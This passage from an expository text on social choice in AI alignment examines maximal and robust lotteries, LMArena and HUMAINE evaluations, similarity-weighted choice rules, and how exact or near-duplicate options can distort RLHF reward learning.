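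One test used votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare language models, between April and July 2025. Khalaf and colleagues kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes, about 70 per cent on English prompts. The maximal lottery put most of its weight on the strongest model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro. As ρ increased, the robust lottery moved weight to other models, including o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. On votes held back for testing, its win rate rose in the worst-served language group and fell slightly in the best-served groups. The gap between win rates on the original and held-back votes fell from about 6 per cent at ρ = 0 to about 2 per cent at ρ = 1.

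A second test used HUMAINE, a set of comparisons that includes voters' backgrounds. With 15 models and voters grouped by ethnicity, the test showed the same trade-off between the worst-served and best-served groups.

The evidence that the language groups disagree is weaker for individual pairs of models. In the five most disputed pairs, two randomly drawn language groups preferred different models 42 to 47 per cent of the time. But the most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had only 5 votes on Chinese prompts, 10 on Russian and 17 on Polish, so some of these disagreements may be due to chance.

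### The lighter objective loses its share

In the original hospital case, need has weight 0.6 and waiting has weight 0.4. The margin of A over B is 0.2, so A has probability 1 and the longest-waiting patient never goes first. Whenever one objective has more than half the weight, the option it ranks first beats every other option and so has probability 1. With two objectives, the rule can choose randomly only if their weights are equal, and then every lottery is maximal, including one that always chooses A.

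This defeats Peterson's purpose in using a lottery, which was to let lighter reasons sometimes decide. Brandl and colleagues suggest maximal lotteries for coworkers who choose a place for lunch every day. If six coworkers prefer one canteen and four prefer the other, the group will eat at the first canteen every day. Brandl and colleagues also suggest reading the probabilities as shares of time or money, in which case the larger group would get the entire budget.

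A defender can reply that majority rule satisfies more people. Brandl and colleagues cite a comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein in which majority rule gave voters higher expected satisfaction than the proportional lottery when there were two options. This is a good argument if the aim is to satisfy as many voters as possible on each occasion, but it does not address the objection that the same four colleagues should not lose every time.

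Adjusting the rule slightly cannot restore proportionality, because the argument about the compromise C shows that no composition-consistent rule can choose proportionally between two options. Someone who wants proportional shares must either accept a condition weaker than composition consistency, such as the one random dictatorship meets, or decide in advance which options count as variants.

Even when the maximal lottery randomises, its probabilities can be far from the weights. In the cycle of A, B and D, suppose need has weight 0.49, waiting 0.26 and cost 0.25. The probabilities are then 0.50 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.48 for D. Waiting has slightly more weight than cost, but B, which ranks first on waiting, is almost never chosen, while D, which ranks first on cost, is chosen nearly half the time. If the weights become 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24, A's probability rises to 1.

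Anyone who can influence the weights can gain from such jumps. If B's backer gets the hospital to list waiting twice, each time with its full weight of 4, against 6 for need, B's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.57 under random dictatorship and from 0 to 1 under the maximal lottery.

Like random dictatorship, maximal lotteries ignore how strongly each objective prefers one option to another. If three equally weighted objectives have different favourites but all rank the same compromise second, the compromise beats each favourite by two to one. Maximal lotteries then choose it with probability 1, while random dictatorship chooses it with probability 0. That is a good result if the compromise is nearly as good as each favourite, but maximal lotteries also choose the compromise if it is barely better than each objective's third choice.

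A false ranking can also benefit the objective it represents. In the equally weighted cycle, truthful rankings give each option a probability of 1/3. If the ranking for waiting instead places D above B, D beats both rivals and wins with certainty. Suppose that, for waiting, B has a value of 1, D has 0.9 and A has 0. The false ranking then raises the expected value for waiting from 0.63 to 0.9. Brandl and colleagues note that no single voter can gain in this way if one option already beats every other under the truthful rankings.

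A hospital that is unsure of its weights could use a robust lottery, which can give some probability to the option favored by the lighter objective. If up to a fifth of the total weight might belong to the other objective, need's true weight is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the robust lottery chooses A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. If the uncertainty is at most a tenth, A keeps probability 1. If the weights could be anything, each option has probability 1/2. The probability of B therefore depends on both how much waiting matters and how unsure the hospital is about the weights.

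## Near-duplicates, and rewards learned from comparisons

Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries protect against added options only if those options are clones, and near-duplicates may not be, as the earlier example of the room down the corridor showed. Suppose the hospital gives equal weight to need, waiting time and cost. Option A (sickest first) costs 100 dollars and option B (longest-waiting first) costs 101. A is better on need and cost, and B is better only on waiting time, so B is chosen with probability 1/3 under random dictatorship and 0 under the maximal lottery. B's backer then adds B′, which uses the same room with the heating turned down a little. It costs 99 dollars and is slightly worse than B on need and waiting time.

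| Objective | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Need | A, B, B′ |
| Waiting | B, B′, A |
| Cost | B′, A, B |

A's cost is now between those of B and B′, so B and B′ are not clones. B's kind probability rises to 2/3 under random dictatorship. It also rises to 2/3 under the maximal lottery, because A beats B, B beats B′ and B′ beats A. The same would happen if the costs differed by a cent, since a ranking doesn't record the size of a difference. In their review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that near-copies can affect a maximal lottery however close they are to the original.

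A program can find and merge exact copies before the draw, but it will miss a copy with one word changed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that language models rarely produce the same text twice, while an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym is a realistic near-copy.

### Dividing an option's weight by its similarity to the menu

One remedy is to reduce an option's weight according to how much of the menu resembles it. Let s(a, b) be the similarity of two options, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. The summed similarity of option a is

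S(a) = s(a, a₁) + s(a, a₂) + … + s(a, aₙ),

which includes its similarity to itself. The agent then chooses each option with a probability proportional to w(a)/S(a) instead of w(a).

Suppose the menu contains n exact copies of an option with weight w, and nothing else resembles them. Each copy has a summed similarity of n, so its weight falls to w/n, and the copies have a total weight of w, the same as a single copy on its own. With three identical rooms, B's kind probability therefore stays at 0.4.

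Near-copies gain a little. If any two of n variants have similarity s, their combined weight is

nw / (1 + (n − 1)s).

With a similarity of 0.9, three rooms raise B's combined weight from 4 to 4.29 and its kind probability to 0.42. More rooms add very little, because the combined weight cannot exceed w/s, which is 4.44 here. Nested logit has no such ceiling for a fixed λ above zero. However, the ceiling holds only if the backer keeps the variants similar to one another, which the backer has no reason to do.

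Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, used this formula to help robots predict how people move. Roboticists often assume that people choose paths by softmax. But a person can usually pass an obstacle on either side by many slightly different paths, so softmax favours the side with more room for variation. The LESS model (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") adapts Gul and colleagues' attribute rule to such paths. It describes each path by numerical features and makes similarity fall with the distance d between them:

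s = exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

In an online experiment, 40 people could pass an obstacle by one path on the left or its mirror image on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another 37 people had two more paths on the right, each as long as the first. Softmax predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, and LESS predicts that it would stay at 47.5 per cent. The observed share, 41 per cent, differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the result is also compatible with a small cloning effect. A nested logit with λ of about 0.24 would predict 41 per cent.

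A robot can also use such a model in reverse to infer what people want from what they do. If someone demonstrates a path that has many similar alternatives, softmax gives that path a low probability even if the person likes it, so the robot learns too little from it. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. From a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent results than softmax in two of the three tasks, mainly with small samples. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few unusual paths dominated the softmax inference every time, which would make its results consistent without making them accurate.

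### Weights based on distance alone

LESS divides weights by a formula chosen because it works for exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, begin instead with conditions that any such weights should meet. Their main application is tests of AI models that combine scores on many tasks, where a group of similar tasks would count too much. The same weights could serve as a base distribution over acts, which the agent then multiplies by the acts' forces. They require that

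- every option has a positive weight;
- options in symmetrical positions have equal weights;
- options that are very close together have nearly equal weights;
- moving the options slightly changes their weights only slightly;
- adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of options outside its neighbourhood.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the second and third conditions conflict with another requirement that seems natural, which is that a cluster of near-copies should have about the same total weight as the option it replaced. Suppose one option stands alone and three others form a distant cluster, in which two are extremely close together and the third is slightly further away. If the cluster counts as one option, it has weight 1/2. Within it, the close pair also counts as one, so the third option has weight 1/4 and each member of the pair has 1/8. These weights stay the same however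 small the whole cluster is, so two nearly identical options can have weights that differ by a factor of two.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the condition on total weight. In their construction, every point in the space is a voter who approves all options within distance r and divides one vote equally among them. An option's weight is its share of all the votes. They prove that these weights meet all five conditions in Euclidean space, where an option's neighbourhood extends to distance 2r.

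If an option has no neighbours within 2r, copying it leaves its total weight unchanged, because the copies appeal to the same voters. But copies can take weight from nearby options. Suppose two options on a line are a distance r apart, each with weight 1/2, and a third of the voters approve both. If the first option is copied, the voters who approve both options give two thirds of their votes to the first option and its copy, instead of half to the first option alone. This raises the first option's combined weight to 5/9, or about 0.56. With more copies, the combined weight approaches 2/3, because the voters who approve only the second option still vote for that option.

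Calculating the weights exactly may be impractical, because n overlapping neighbourhoods can form up to about 2ⁿ regions. Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose estimating the weights from random points. For a menu of 100 options, their bound requires about 415 million points per option to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that every weight is accurate to within 0.01. Smaller samples may work well in practice, but they don't carry that guarantee.

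### Duplicates in the data from which a reward is learned

So far we have taken the options' weights or utilities as given. Developers of language models often learn them from people's choices, and duplicates can distort the learned values before any lottery takes place. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called annotators see two answers to a question and say which they prefer. A program learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a number, called a reward, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

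The usual assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, under which an annotator prefers answer x to answer y with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

This is softmax with two options and a temperature of 1. The program uses maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, usually with an added penalty for large rewards. If all annotators had the same rewards and followed the model exactly, copies would do no harm given enough data, because one set of rewards would fit every pair. Copies become a problem when annotators disagree and no single set of rewards can fit all their choices.

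If we ignore the penalty, the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, equal its average win rate in the data. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the learned rewards rank the answers by average win rate. This is the Borda ranking, which can change when someone adds a clone, as in the example of the hospital's cold room. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

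Procaccia and colleagues use the link to prove that the standard method fails even with exact copies. Their example has three answers and three groups of annotators. Within each group, the odds of preferring an answer to the one ranked just below it are ten to one.

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 30% | c, a, b |
| 30% | b, c, a |

Overall, a beats b in 64 per cent of comparisons, b beats c in 64 per cent, and c beats a in 55 per cent. Each answer's Borda score below is the sum of its win rates, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

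| Answer | Score with one c | Score with two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 each |

The copy of c moves b ahead of a, although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. Under a Luce rule, someone who wanted b to win would add copies of b, but here they would add copies of c, which b usually beats and a usually doesn't.

### A reward that near-copies barely change

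Procaccia and colleagues call a learning method *robust to approximate clones* if, for every menu and every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε above zero such that adding any answer within ε of one already on the menu changes the reward of each existing answer by at most δ. The reward of the new answer must also be within δ of the reward of the answer it nearly copies. The definition assumes representative data, meaning that win rates in the data match those in the whole population of annotators.

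A program can make the standard method safe against exact copies by merging their data. Merging everything within some fixed distance would not meet the definition, which covers every tolerance, however small. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer on the menu. If v(x) is this share, their method chooses the rewards that maximise

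the sum over all pairs of v(x) × v(y) × p(x beats y) × ln[exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))],

minus a penalty in which each squared reward also has weight v(x). The resulting rewards rank answers by a weighted win rate. In the example, if a, b and c each have weight 1/3, a copy of c divides c's weight with it. Wins against c and its copy then count as much together as wins against c did before, and a stays ahead.

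The main theorem shows that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards for any two answers differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those answers. The proof has three steps.

1. Near-copies mainly take weight from the original, so giving all of a near-copy's weight back to the original nearly restores the old weights, and the rewards barely change.
2. Dividing that weight between two exact copies changes no reward, because the weighted win rates stay the same.
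3. Replacing one exact copy with the near-copy changes its win rates slightly, so the rewards also change only slightly.

The required distance ε can depend on the menu, and adding an answer creates a new menu. The theorem therefore doesn't give one distance that is safe for both the first near-copy and the thousandth. The bound in the proof becomes looser as the smallest weight shrinks, and near-copies tend to have small weights.

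The weights can jump even when the rewards do not. In one example, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and answers occupy three of its corners. The answer in the top right corner has weight 0.375. Adding a near-copy one tenth of the way along the top edge from that corner gives the near-copy a weight of 0.395 and reduces the original's to 0.025. The near-copy would still get almost all the weight even if it were much closer. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise the method for this reason. The jump matters little if the weights are only used to help estimate rewards, since the two answers have similar rewards anyway. But in a lottery that used these weights as base probabilities, a near-copy could take almost all of the original's probability.

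A stable reward may still be inaccurate. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average reward from comparisons when annotators differ. Suppose every annotator chooses b over a with odds of two to one, so a wins a third of the time. The data would be the same if half the annotators chose b with odds of 99 to one and the other half chose a with odds of about 1.9 to one. But the average gap between the rewards of b and a is 0.69 in the first population and 1.97 in the second.

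### Descriptions of Paris

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. They also used it to simulate three types of annotator. The first type, 40 per cent of the population, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and was very uninterested in food. The other two types made up 30 per cent each. One ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the other ranked art first, then food, then romance.

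They produced two sets of 1,000 comparisons. For the first set, the program drew the topic of each description at random from food, art and romance. For the second, it drew from those three topics and "restaurants", a near-copy of food. They then trained small neural networks to predict rewards from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

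With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the first set and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the three topics had roughly the same average rewards in both sets. The results were similar under a second definition of the space of possible answers.

The annotators' preferences have the same cyclic pattern as the three groups in the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can still occur with real text and neural networks, where each answer appears in only one comparison. It does not estimate how often the effect occurs, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. Language models may not divide their answers so sharply by topic, and human annotators may not disagree in a cycle.

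### From rewards to probabilities

Changes in the learned rewards are separate from changes in what the language model produces. In the ideal case, training gives each answer the probability from the earlier base distribution formula, with the answer's probability before this training as its base probability, its learned reward in place of utility, and a number β in place of 1/T. β sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

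Suppose the original model gives the answers a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each. Without the penalty for large rewards, the standard method learns rewards of about 0.12, 0 and −0.12. If someone adds a copy of c to the comparisons, the rewards become about 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09. With β = 20, these small changes lower the probability of a from 0.91 to 0.12 and raise that of b from 0.08 to 0.87. Copying c in the training data doesn't affect the original model's probabilities, so the change comes entirely from the rewards. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can magnify errors in this way.

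Robust rewards don't replace a clone-proof lottery. Suppose a robust method keeps the rewards at 0.12, 0 and −0.12, and an assistant then applies softmax at a temperature of 1 to a list of candidate answers. If c has one entry, its probability is 0.29. If it has two, their combined probability is 0.45, although no reward has changed. To prevent this, the assistant also has to divide c's base probability between the two entries or reduce their weights by similarity.

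Halpern and colleagues describe *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model directly on pairwise preferences, without learning a reward. Its target is the maximal lottery when there is a single question with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for departing from the original model. Targeting the maximal lottery removes the problem with exact copies but not the one with near-copies.

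### Who chooses the distance

All of these methods use the distances between options instead of deciding which options are copies. Halpern and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "relative to a fixed geometry". Someone who knows that geometry can place variants just far enough apart to count separately.

Suppose the hospital measures the distance between two entries for B as the number of metres between their rooms, and treats A as far from every entry for B. B's backer lists three rooms along a corridor, each with force 4. The table shows B's kind probability under LESS with a bandwidth of 5 metres and under Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights with a radius of 5 metres.

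| Distance between neighbouring rooms | LESS | Berriaud and Wattenhofer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 metre | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 5 metres | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 10 metres | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 15 metres | 0.66 | 0.67 |

When the rooms are 10 metres apart, twice the radius, no voter approves two of them, and each room has the full weight of a separate option. B is then as likely to be chosen as under the weighted force rule. LESS has no sharp threshold, but it gives nearly the same result at 15 metres. The backer would gain little by filling the gaps between the rooms, because B's combined weight depends mainly on how much space its variants cover.

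More dimensions leave room for more near-duplicates that are far enough apart to count separately. If the distance counts eight independent details, and the backer can vary each by 10 metres or its equivalent, the 256 combinations are all at least 10 metres apart. Under Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights, each counts as a full option, and the probability of choosing an option of B's kind is 0.99. A larger radius would prevent this attack, but it would also make more options that really differ share weight. If a program fitted the bandwidth or radius to the menu, anyone who added entries would have some influence over that setting.

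These attacks are easiest when the distance includes details that the objectives ignore, such as the position of a room. The hospital could measure distance only by the options' degrees on need and waiting, so that all three rooms would count as one option. But different acts can also have the same degrees, so three patients who have waited equally long would count as one option too, even if the hospital wants to give each of them a separate chance. Bobu and colleagues faced a similar choice with two mirror-image paths around an obstacle. The paths are equally long, so a similarity based only on length would treat them as the same path. LESS therefore lets features that don't affect the reward affect similarity.

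A distance that leaves out something important creates the opposite problem. If the distance ignores delays, the rule treats the delayed version of A as a copy of A. Dividing by similarity then gives the pair their average force, so the total probability of A's kind falls to one half, as in the earlier example of average forces. The delayed version accounts for a quarter of that half, so the patient who needs help at once has only a 3/8 probability of getting it.

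Such mistakes are easy to make with text. "Give 5 milligrams" and "give 50 milligrams" differ by one character, and an embedding may place them close together, although an annotator who cares about safety would rate them very differently. The robustness theorem assumes that rewards change gradually with distance. If they change steeply, the theorem still holds, but only for near-copies that are extremely close.

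The hospital could instead count two options as close only if they are close on every objective. A large difference in cost would then make them count as separate even if they agreed on everything else, whereas averaging over 20 features would shrink that difference to a twentieth. The backer could make an option count separately by varying it on only one objective, but the variation would have to be one that the objective measures, so making a variant more distinct could also weaken it.
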